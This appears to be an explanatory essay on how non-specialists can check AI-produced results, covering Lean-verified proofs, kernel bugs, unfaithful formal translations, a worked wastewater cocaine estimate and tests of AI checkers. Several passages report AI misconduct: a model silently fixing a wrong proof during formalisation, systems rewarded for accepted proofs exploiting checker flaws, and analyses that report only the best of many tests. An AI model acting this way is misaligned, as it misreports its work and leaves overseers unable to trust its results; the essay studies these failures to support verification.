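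Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis. People do not yet understand the proof well, and Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered the mathematics around the argument. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he attributed the lack of a paper in his note to a length of more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. The true length was about 60,000. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, written with three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so readers still need the Lean proof to follow the whole argument.

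On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in Masullo's proof. This put a proof that people could read in doubt, while mathematicians had good reason to accept Alpöge's even though nobody had read it.

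### Hundreds of papers at once

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, only supplying code to go with each paper. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard sees no reason to expect the rest to fail any of the four tests, but as of mid-November many of the results had not yet been through all of them.

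The three papers that OpenAI has retracted, because of a sign error, had no Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs prevent errors. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

Even when the Lean code does prove the main theorem, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without noting the change and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original would have accepted a wrong argument.

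Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that the written proof still needs an ordinary review. This matters mainly to someone who wants to use the lemma, not just the theorem.

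### How often the translation is wrong

Most results have no formal statement in Mathlib, so an AI system often has to translate them. Researchers call a translation faithful if the formal statement means the same as the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports a pilot on graduate-level analysis in which 19% of translations were unfaithful.

They also tested ways of catching unfaithful translations, using 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. Lean's check that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the unfaithful translations, and an AI judge caught 63.3%. Their own method caught 89.6%, while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. It assumes that two statements mean the same if they have the same consequences and follow from the same assumptions. An AI system writes test statements that should or should not follow from the original, and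 Lean's automatic provers try to establish whether they follow from the translation.

If 19% of translations are unfaithful, 190 of every 1,000 are wrong. The AI judge would let through about 70 of these, and the better method about 20. A statement that passes the better method would be faithful about 97.5% of the time. That is useful, but this check is far weaker than the kernel's check of the proof, and the combined result is only as reliable as the translation check.

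AI judges also differ in the mistakes they make. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an audit in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as properly formalised were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never passed a weakened statement, but it recognised only 52.4% of the good ones. For someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem, GPT-6 Sol is a much better judge, because its mistaken rejections only waste time.

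*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates each step of an undergraduate's written proof into Lean, checks it and shows the student in plain language how it read the step. The system misread about 2% of correct steps and about 19% of incorrect ones. Accurate reading matters most for incorrect steps, because a system that repairs a mistake while translating it, as ChatGPT-6 did with the factors, will mark the mistaken step as correct. If this happened with every misread incorrect step, the system would miss about 19% of incorrect steps, even with a perfect kernel. Guo and colleagues therefore want users to confirm the system's reading before they trust its verdict. Students can do this because they know what they meant, but someone who receives a proof from an AI system may not know what the theorem was supposed to say.

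In larger projects, labels can mislead even when each proof is sound. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a campaign to find a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers. Of its 289 separate entries, 87.9% were labelled "Proved". Five of the campaign's ten missions were marked as proved, but only three of those five had their claims proved in full. The other two were proved only for particular constants. In one session, an AI model added 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none brought the open target any closer.

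### A bug in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program and can contain errors. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, made with AI assistance. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. According to the developers' August account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after his report.

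According to Lean's release note of July 2026, the bug worked even against the comparison program recommended for untrusted proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's release note of September 2026 lists three more kernel flaws, now fixed, which the developers found by using AI to attack the system.

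An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger such a flaw. The danger is a producer that tries anything that might pass, as an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may do. Using several checkers helps because the producer must find a flaw in each and exploit them all in one proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after these repairs, and for it to be wrong, the flaws would have to include one in a checker whose soundness has been formally proved.

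### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it elsewhere, and that formal verification cannot replace any of this. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's papers and raise three objections.

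One problem is that definitions are hard to get right. Euler showed that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for another century before they could say exactly which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes when they write formal definitions, and the measured rates of unfaithful translation support this. Ordinary proofs have the same weakness, however, and a formal definition gives critics something exact to test. The Riemann hypothesis is also a counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that, for truly interesting theorems, the arguments over definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure.

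They also say a reader must trust the language model that found the argument, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. But the kernel checks the finished proof whatever produced it, so the reader need not trust the language model, and the translation matters only where it affects the statement. Trust in the kernel, the compiler and the operating system is still necessary, although running different checkers on different machines makes a shared failure less likely. DeMillo and Lipton warn that one false axiom in a common library would let people prove anything. That is true, but the axiom would show up when a checker listed the axioms behind a theorem. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a strange definition in a minor lemma cannot make a faithful main theorem false once the kernel has accepted the complete proof.

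Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is of little use even if it is correct, because readers learn only whether it has been verified. Mathematicians want methods they can use on other problems. Fukui largely agrees, and calls the gap between what mathematicians have proved and what they understand an "understanding debt". But knowing whether the proof has been verified is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem. Fukui also thinks the social process has moved rather than disappeared. People now argue about the statement before the proof arrives, and work on understanding the proof afterwards.

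Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a subtler objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but says this is basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians should count a theorem as known only once they have studied the proof and convinced themselves that it is true. Lean can mechanise a sceptic's demand for a reason at each step, but in his view its certificate is a poor substitute for a person's own doubt.

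He is right that most people who accept such a result are appealing to authority, since hardly anyone has run the 62-gigabyte file and everyone else relies on those who did. But a non-mathematician would otherwise have to rely on two or three referees, whose reading nobody can repeat. The people who ran the file published their logs and commands, so a sceptic with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

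Human experts can still benefit from reading a proof that a computer has checked. In early November 2026 an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. To answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, they cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reported that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. Their understanding adds a great deal for researchers in the field, who can now use the argument elsewhere, but someone who only needs the theorem gains little beyond some reassurance that the certified statement is the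 intended one.

### What still takes a specialist

A non-mathematician can make several useful checks. She can find out whether the formal statement existed before the proof, either in Mathlib or in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. Fukui advises more scrutiny when the proof's author also chose the statement. She can see which axioms the proof uses, and whether unconnected people have compiled it and run several checkers. She can also rerun the check on the Riemann proof. Sutherland gives the commands and says that the fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on 64 processor threads. If the statement is short, she can try small values such as 0 and 1 in it, which exposes the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

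Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had never written any Lean when he submitted a sixty-page paper on magic squares to a number theory journal. He claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof without looking for the error, and suggested formalising it with the help of AI agents. Lean accepted large parts of the argument, but one step failed the check. When Fukui wrote down the claim that this step needed, he saw that his paper had not proved it. He had shown that a certain expression was not the square of another expression, but he needed to show that its value was never a square number. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of any expression of that kind, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

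But Fukui's theorem was easy to state. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem of geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, because an error in one entry would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning is good for a theorem that almost any error in the definitions would make false, but it can't detect an error that only makes the statement too weak. Only someone who knows both the subject and Lean can reliably notice that kind of error.

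The ecologist might use Lean to confirm the theorem behind the economists' method in her seagrass analysis. The theorem is that the method separates causes from coincidences if certain assumptions hold. No proof assistant can check whether her bays satisfy those assumptions, because that is an empirical question.

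## Checking a cross-field result part by part

No single check covers the seagrass analysis, but the ecologist can check each part with a method that suits it. The accepted checks differ by field. Physicists look for mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, while medical researchers run clinical trials. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright sees no single framework that could verify every scientific claim.

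Suppose an AI system analyses a city's sewage and estimates how much cocaine the residents use, for a health official who knows statistics but no chemistry, hydrology or pharmacology. The body turns part of each dose of cocaine into benzoylecgonine, which leaves in the urine and reaches the sewage works. Chemists measure its concentration there, multiply by the volume of sewage, convert the result to cocaine and divide by the population. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) uses the same kind of measurement to compare 115 cities. EUDA's *Wastewater analysis and drugs* (2026) lists analytical chemistry, physiology, biochemistry, sewage engineering and epidemiology among the fields involved.

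Say the laboratory finds 1 microgram of benzoylecgonine per litre, the works receives 100 million litres a day, and the sewers serve 500,000 people. That makes 100 grams of benzoylecgonine a day, or 200 milligrams for every 1,000 people. The system multiplies by a correction factor of 3.59 to turn benzoylecgonine into cocaine:

$$\frac{1\ \mu\text{g/L} \times 100{,}000{,}000\ \text{L/day} \times 3.59}{500{,}000\ \text{people}} = 718\ \text{mg per day per 1,000 people}$$

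The first three numbers are illustrative, but the factor is real. McCulloch, Bergen-Cico and colleagues (2026) applied it to the dormitories of an American university in *Comparison of self-reported survey and wastewater-based epidemiology measures of cocaine use*.

The official can check the estimate in five steps:

1. List the claims that the result depends on, including those the text leaves unstated.
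2. Mark the ones that carry the conclusion.
3. Sort them by field.
4. Choose a check for each.
5. Check the interfaces, where one field's output becomes another field's input.

She can find the claims the conclusion depends on by changing each one and checking whether the answer changes. Doubling the population halves the estimate, but a wrong date in a paragraph on the method's history doesn't affect it. For literature reviews, MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, similarly suggests looking up the 20 to 30 percent of citations that are central to the argument and spot-checking the others.

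| Claim | Field | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The sewage contains 1 µg of benzoylecgonine per litre | Analytical chemistry | Repeat measurements, and samples of known concentration |
| 100 million litres a day reach the works | Hydrology | The works' flow records for the same days |
| Little benzoylecgonine breaks down on the way | Chemistry, sewage engineering | Published tests in real sewage |
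| 1 mg of benzoylecgonine stands for 3.59 mg of cocaine | Pharmacology | The source of the factor, and the studies behind it |
| 500,000 people used the sewers | Demography | Census, commuter and visitor figures |
| The days sampled were typical | Statistics | Samples from other days and seasons |
| The benzoylecgonine came from people who took cocaine | Chemistry | The ratio of benzoylecgonine to cocaine in the sewage |

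Her own training helps her check the claim about typical days. In more than three-quarters of the cities that EUDA monitored, loads were higher from Friday to Monday than in the middle of the week, so a sample from a single Wednesday would probably give too low a figure.

### What the official can check herself

She can check the units without knowing any chemistry, and the arithmetic takes a minute. Micrograms per litre times litres per day gives micrograms per day, as it should.

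She can also check whether the answer is a sensible size. McCulloch and colleagues took a typical dose of cocaine to be 30 to 70 mg, so 718 mg is between 10 and 24 doses a day for every 1,000 people. If the system had confused milligrams with grams, its answer would have implied at least ten doses a day for every resident. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Illicit and pharmaceutical drug consumption estimated via wastewater analysis. Part B*, estimated 1,260 mg per 1,000 people for a British urban area of 3.4 million, which makes 718 believable. But 300 or 1,500 would have been believable too, so a check on size catches errors of a factor of a thousand but misses most errors of a factor of two.

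Next she can look up the correction factor. McCulloch and colleagues do give 3.59 and credit it to an earlier study. With a little more work, she can find the assumption behind the number. A molecule of cocaine is about 1.05 times as heavy as one of benzoylecgonine, and 1.05 divided by 3.59 is 0.29, so using the factor means assuming that 29% of the cocaine people take leaves the body as benzoylecgonine. Jones and colleagues averaged the results of several small studies and got about 30%.

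But she then finds that Zuccato, Chiabrando and colleagues (2005), in *Cocaine in surface waters*, assumed 45% and therefore used a factor of 2.33. With their factor, the same sewage gives 466 mg instead of 718. The Home Office's *Wastewater Analysis*, a British government report published in April 2026, still lists 45%. An AI system could cite either factor correctly, and looking up the citation would show only that somebody used the number. Choosing between the two takes a pharmacologist, partly because the percentage depends on whether people smoke the drug or snort it.

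### Where one field hands over to another

Every part of a calculation can be right and the result still wrong if a number means one thing in one part and something else in the next. This is an easy mistake to make with the sewage literature, where three different quantities are given in "milligrams per 1,000 people per day": the benzoylecgonine in the sewage, the pure cocaine estimated from it, and the diluted cocaine that dealers sell.

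If the AI system compared the city's 718 mg with published figures for other cities, it could wrongly rank the city among the highest in Europe for cocaine use. *Spatio‐temporal assessment of illicit drug use at large scale* (González‐Mariño, Baz‐Lomba and colleagues, 2019), a study of 120 cities, found the highest weekly means, 600 to 900 mg, in places such as London, Amsterdam, Zurich and Antwerp. But those figures are for benzoylecgonine, as are EUDA's, and the city's figure for benzoylecgonine is 200 mg. That is below the average in the European cities with the longest records, which was 329 to 373 mg in 2014–17. The Home Office's estimates for 16 English sites, between 3,206 and 4,975 mg depending on the year, are for cocaine at street purity and can't be compared with either of the city's figures. Checking the units would not reveal any of this, since the units match. The official has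 to ask which substance each figure measures, and at what purity.

The dormitory study by McCulloch and colleagues seems to contain a slip of this kind. They could not measure the flow from each building, so they assumed that each resident produces 190 to 265 litres of wastewater a day. At the first location they found 50 nanograms of benzoylecgonine per litre. Multiplying by the flow and by 3.59 gives 34 to 48 mg of cocaine per 1,000 people. Dividing by a dose of 30 to 70 mg gives 0.49 to 1.59 doses per 1,000 people, with a midpoint of 1.04. These numbers match the paper's exactly. If each user takes one dose, about 0.1% of residents used cocaine that day.

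The paper gives 0.3%. The authors appear to have read 1.04 as the number of doses in the building and divided it by the number of residents (about 370, based on the other figures). The same extra division would explain why their estimates of caffeine use ranged from 7% of residents at one location to 37% at another, a spread that made them suspect a problem with the sampling sites. Without the extra division, the estimates range from 13.5% to 19.5%.

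By luck, the mistake doesn't change the study's headline figure, that 0.12% of students used cocaine. The four locations average about 1,000 residents each, so the mistake cancels out in the total. A reader who recalculated only the headline figure would have found nothing wrong. Finding the mistake takes a calculator and no knowledge of chemistry, but the reader has to think to look in the right place.

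The ecologist should look for similar handovers between fields in her forty pages. A chemist may report sulphide per litre of the water between grains of mud, while a seagrass study gives the harmful level per kilogram of mud. If the system compared the two directly, it could wrongly place her bays above or below the harmful level even if both numbers were right.

### Claims missing from the list

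The official's list will leave out claims that she doesn't realize could be wrong. She would probably think of measurement error, but she is less likely to wonder what happens to benzoylecgonine during several hours in a sewer, or whether the people who used the toilets were the ones the census counted.

Losses in the sewers and the number of people using them both affect the estimate. González‐Mariño and colleagues put the loss of benzoylecgonine in the sewers at less than 10% in most conditions. A 10% loss would raise the estimate from 718 to 798 mg. Adding 100,000 visitors to the 500,000 residents would lower it from 718 to 598 mg. Somebody might also have flushed cocaine down a toilet without taking it. Zuccato and colleagues guarded against this by comparing benzoylecgonine with unchanged cocaine, because a dumped packet would briefly shift the ratio towards cocaine.

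An easy way to find such claims is to read what others who used the same method wrote about its limitations. The Home Office's annex covers commuters, tourists, dumped drugs and losses in the sewers in a few pages of plain English. EUDA describes researchers using mobile phone data to estimate how many people were in an area on the day. The official doesn't need to know pharmacology to notice that her AI system's report mentions none of this.

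Judging how much an omission matters is harder. Ignoring breakdown matters little for cocaine, but the substance that identifies heroin in sewage has a half-life of about 7 hours at 20 °C, according to laboratory tests cited by the Home Office. Roughly 70% of it would be gone after 12 hours in a sewer at that temperature. If an AI system reused the cocaine calculation for heroin, the units and arithmetic would be correct, but the answer could be too low by a factor of three.

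### Checks that need little knowledge of the field

Physicists often check a formula against limiting cases, where some quantity is set to an extreme value and the answer is obvious. If heavy rain doubles the flow and halves the concentration, the estimate should stay the same, and it does.

The method can expose errors in formulas that a non-specialist could never have derived. Researchers often correct for breakdown using the percentage by which the concentration changes on the way to the works. *Analysis of crude wastewater from two treatment plants in South Wales* prints this correction as

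$$\frac{100}{100 \times \text{stability}}.$$

If nothing breaks down, the change is 0% and the correction should be 1, but the South Wales paper's formula divides by zero. Jones and colleagues use a plus sign where that paper has a multiplication sign, and their version gives 1 when nothing breaks down and 1.11 when a tenth is lost. The multiplication sign is probably a misprint, but checking whether it affected the paper's results would require the original calculations.

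Recomputing published figures is often worthwhile even without the raw data. The Home Office estimates that people in England used 123,000 kg of cocaine in the year to July 2025, worth £9.8 billion. Dividing the value by the weight gives about £80 a gram, a price that a drugs officer could confirm or dispute. Dividing the weight by 365 days and by England's population, roughly 58.6 million, gives about 5,750 mg a day per 1,000 people. Yet the 16 English sites that the Home Office has followed since 2021 averaged only 4,045 mg in early 2025. One would expect their average to be higher than the national figure, because the programme sampled the major cities first and finds more cocaine in cities than in the countryside.

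The two figures don't contradict each other. The national estimate has a margin of 39,400 kg either way, and its lower end corresponds to about 3,900 mg. Differences in months, sites or method might explain the rest of the gap. The official can't tell which of these is responsible, but she can now put that specific question to an expert.

She can also compare a source with its later editions. In April the Home Office reported that cocaine use at the 16 sites had risen by 26% between 2021 and 2025. The Home Office's *Wastewater analysis* (2026), an update published in October, reported a 7% fall in the following year and a 17% rise over the whole period. The figures agree, since 1.26 × 0.93 is about 1.17. This rules out some clerical errors, but it doesn't test anything the two editions have in common, such as the sampling sites.

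A second estimate is better evidence if it avoids the weak points of the first. Jones and colleagues also estimated cocaine use from norbenzoylecgonine, which accounts for only about 1% of a dose, and got 1,387 mg, compared with 1,260 mg from the first estimate. The agreement is reassuring about the chemistry, but both estimates used the same samples, flow records and population figure, so an error in the population figure would have shifted both in the same direction.

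One of the best checks a non-specialist can ask for is a prediction of data the producer did not use, such as the ecologist's three held-back bays. The Home Office's contractors used a statistical model to estimate a national total from 42 English sites. They fitted it to 80% of the sites and compared its predictions with measurements from the other 20%. The report does not give the size of the errors. A held-out test checks only the steps that can make a prediction differ from the observation, so even perfect predictions would not test the correction factor, which the contractors used to calculate both the predictions and the figures they compared them with. If the true percentage is 30 and not 45, every site's figure is wrong in the same proportion and the model still passes the test.

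A final check needs only division. Suppose 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a paper reports their mean as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of answers can give 3.47. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check and called it the GRIM test, for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

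One can calculate how often the GRIM test will miss a wrong mean. With 25 answers, only 25 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random decimals passes a quarter of the time. With 50 answers it passes half the time, and with 100 or more it always passes. A correct mean can also fail, for instance when two people skipped the question and the paper doesn't mention it. A failure shows that something in the paper is wrong or missing, but not whether the problem is the mean, the number of people or the description of the question.

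### Planting errors to test the checker

The official may want an AI system to check the claims she can't. She then needs to know how often it misses a mistake, and she can find out by planting some mistakes and counting how many it misses.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol for testing how well an AI system evaluates work. A chemist takes a case with a verified answer and makes copies, each containing one known error. The system evaluates the sound case and each altered copy in a fresh conversation, first in response to an ordinary request and then under some pressure. The chemist can then see how often it misses the errors and whether it finds fault with the sound case.

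Lavinda tried this in July 2026 with the free version of ChatGPT and a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid. When simply asked for an evaluation, the system caught three of the five errors, including a yield above 100%. It missed a shortage of hydrogen peroxide and a change from 2.75 millilitres of cyclohexene to 2.75 litres, a thousand times too much. It accepted the larger volume, concluded that the peroxide must have run out first, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%, and praised the purity of the product.

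Lavinda then told the system that a teaching assistant had looked at the results and thought something was wrong. The system found both errors it had missed, but after correcting the litres to millilitres it kept the yield of 51.2%, when the right figure was about 55.5%. When told the same thing about the sound case, it kept its correct calculation and raised some speculative doubts. Telling a system to look for trouble therefore seems to make it miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, which a checker should usually accept. The experiment doesn't show whether mentioning an authority helped or whether simply asking twice did.

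With one run per case, the numbers are very rough. Three catches out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. To be 95% confident that a checker misses fewer than one error in twenty, someone would have to plant 59 errors and see it catch them all. That is a lot of work for one sewage report, but more reasonable for an office that receives such reports every week.

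The official could plant useful errors without help, such as moving a decimal point in the factor, swapping the flow for another city's, or comparing 718 mg with figures for benzoylecgonine. She could also delete the paragraph on commuters and see whether the AI checker flags the omission, since omissions are the errors she is least likely to notice herself. Her test would still be biased towards errors she can imagine. A pharmacologist would plant subtler ones, which the checker would probably miss more often.

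### How small doubts add up

Checking part by part can give a false sense of safety, because each part may look nearly certain while the whole is not. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 97% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

With twenty such claims, the chance that all are right is 54%. To be 90% sure of all ten, the official would need to be about 99% sure of each.

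Claims in the same report are rarely independent. If one careless source supplied several of them, their errors tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that every claim is right than if the errors were independent. Other relationships between the errors can lower that chance, but not by much. If each of ten claims has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is at least 70%, because ten 3% chances of error can't add up to more than 30%.

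This arithmetic also helps the official decide where to spend effort. If a check catches two-thirds of wrong claims and never rejects a right one, each claim that passes is about 99% likely to be right, and if all ten pass, they are about 90% likely to all be right. Verifying seven claims beyond doubt and leaving the other three unchecked gives almost the same result, 91%. She should also count each handover between fields as a claim. A calculation that passes through four fields has at least three handovers, and a list of facts will not include them unless she adds them.

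Numbers are usually off by some amount, and the errors can compound. In the sewage estimate, a concentration, a flow and a factor that are each 10% too high, with a population 10% too low, would make the answer 48% too high. Random errors partly cancel, so four independent errors of about 10% produce a typical error of about 20%. Jones and colleagues estimated the combined error by simulation. They gave each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and looked at how the answers spread. Their estimate of 1,260 mg had a range of 1,074 to 1,494 mg, which widened to 960 to 1,662 mg when they allowed for differences between days. Earlier estimates had usually included only the laboratory's measurement error, which is very small, so they looked far more precise than they were. Jones and colleagues published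 their calculation as a spreadsheet, so a statistician who knows no chemistry can rerun it with her own ranges.

### Where AI research reports go wrong

The best evidence on which claims in an AI system's report are most likely to be wrong comes from Kosmos, a system built by Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a research question, Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of its own analysis. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three of these reports and gave them to outside scientists. Without seeing Kosmos's code or citations, the scientists redid the analysis or searched the literature, and marked each statement as supported or refuted.

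They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The paper gives only percentages for each type of statement, but a reader can recover the counts using the reasoning behind the GRIM test, because only one set of whole numbers fits all the percentages and adds up to 102.

| Type of statement | Graded | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Reports of the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
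| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

With only nineteen statements, the true share of accurate synthesis statements could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Still, if synthesis were as reliable as the rest and the statements were independent, a result this poor would turn up less than 2% of the time. Current systems may well make fewer mistakes of every kind than one from 2025. Synthesis will probably remain the weak point for longer, because a faulty program often crashes and anyone can look up a citation, but there is no such signal when a conclusion goes too far.

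One of Kosmos's successes shows how this happens. Researchers gave it measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and it reproduced their unpublished analysis almost exactly. It then considered a rival explanation, that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch instead of recycling them, and ruled it out because it found no strong correlations between those molecules and their raw materials. Mitchener and colleagues note that the data could not settle this, because they recorded amounts at a single moment and the question was about rates. Rerunning the code would have confirmed every number without exposing the problem, which a reader could notice only by knowing what kind of data the conclusion required.

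If the errors were independent, a conclusion that needs one statement of each type would be right about 41% of the time at these rates. The official should therefore check the sentences that join the parts first, which are also not covered by any citation.

How much she can check depends on what the producer hands over. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* audited 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices so that a rerun repeats them, and a trace is a log of what the system did. Only 38% reported any check that their findings were new, and this figure is less reliable than the other two because the coders agreed less about novelty checks than about what each system had released.

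Nine systems were supposed to test their own results and act on them without a person, but seven just reran their own procedure. Only one had an outside check on its results while it worked, a system that predates language models and guided physical experiments in materials science.

The difference between code and traces matters because a system can try many analyses and report the best one. An average Kosmos run includes 166 rounds of data analysis. If each round tested one nonexistent relationship at the usual 5% threshold, about eight would look like discoveries. The code for those eight would run without errors and reproduce the published numbers. A health official who knows statistics would want to see the other 158 tests, and she would need the trace to do so.

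## Learning to see artefacts

A checker who can follow written steps can rerun code and read a trace. Specialists also find faults by looking, often without being able to say how. A radiologist may sense that a chest X-ray is abnormal before she can point to the abnormality, and a microscopist may reject a badly stained slide at a glance. If the ecologist could learn to see faults in an AI system's work the way radiologists see disease, she might not need a chemist.

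The philosopher Michael Polanyi described in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) how such a skill develops. A medical student on a course about lung disease can at first make out little in the X-rays, and suspects the experts of inventing what they describe. He keeps looking at new X-rays as they talk, and after some weeks he begins to see what they mean. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

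People can sometimes explain more of what they know than they thought they could. Sorting day-old chicks by sex was thought to take years of practice. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed an experienced sorter and used the answers to write brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for. Given these instructions, novices who had done little better than guessing matched a group of experts on the same photographs.

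Teaching can also spread a mistaken way of seeing. In *Professional Vision* (1994), the anthropologist Charles Goodwin compared how archaeologists teach students to see differences in soil with an expert's testimony for the defence at the trial of four Los Angeles policemen who had beaten Rodney King. The expert took the jurors through a video of the beating and taught them to see King's movements on the ground as signs of aggression. The archaeology students could check their teacher's claims by digging further, but the jurors had no such way to test the expert's.

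*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that trained intuition deserves trust only if the work contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A trainee radiologist sees thousands of cases, her supervisors correct her, and biopsies later settle some of the disputes. Someone who learns to recognise AI-made pictures in daily life gets worse feedback, because she hears only about the fakes that somebody caught. She takes the convincing fakes for real pictures, and they distort her sense of what real pictures look like.

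*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which feedback helped readers recognise AI writing. The 254 Czech readers saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by the model GPT-4o, and were asked which was human. Readers who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time and improved as they went on, while the others were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve. Among those without feedback, the readers who felt most certain did worse than chance. Many had assumed that AI writing would be stiff and hard to read, and nothing in the test corrected them.

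### Sensitivity and suspicion

An artefact is a visible trace of how an image, text or dataset was made, such as a sixth finger or a phrase that chatbots overuse. Suppose a viewer uses artefacts to tell AI-made images from real photographs. Her hit rate is the share of AI-made images she calls fake, and her false-alarm rate is the share of real photographs she calls fake. She could catch every fake by calling every image fake, so her hit rate alone does not show how well she can tell them apart.

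Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say "fake". It measures the ability by

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A viewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell real from fake. A viewer who catches 80% of fakes and wrongly doubts 20% of real images has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake, she might catch 95% of fakes and doubt 48% of real images, which still gives a d′ of about 1.7. If a training course reported only the fakes she caught, this change would look like a large improvement in her skill.

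Earlier courses had roughly this problem. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on computer-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Two other studies of face training found the same pattern. People in these studies became more likely to call any face fake, but they may also have become better at telling fakes from real faces. If they began by catching 50% of fakes and doubting 20% of real faces, for example, changes like those in Chen's experiment would have raised d′ from 0.84 to 1.20.

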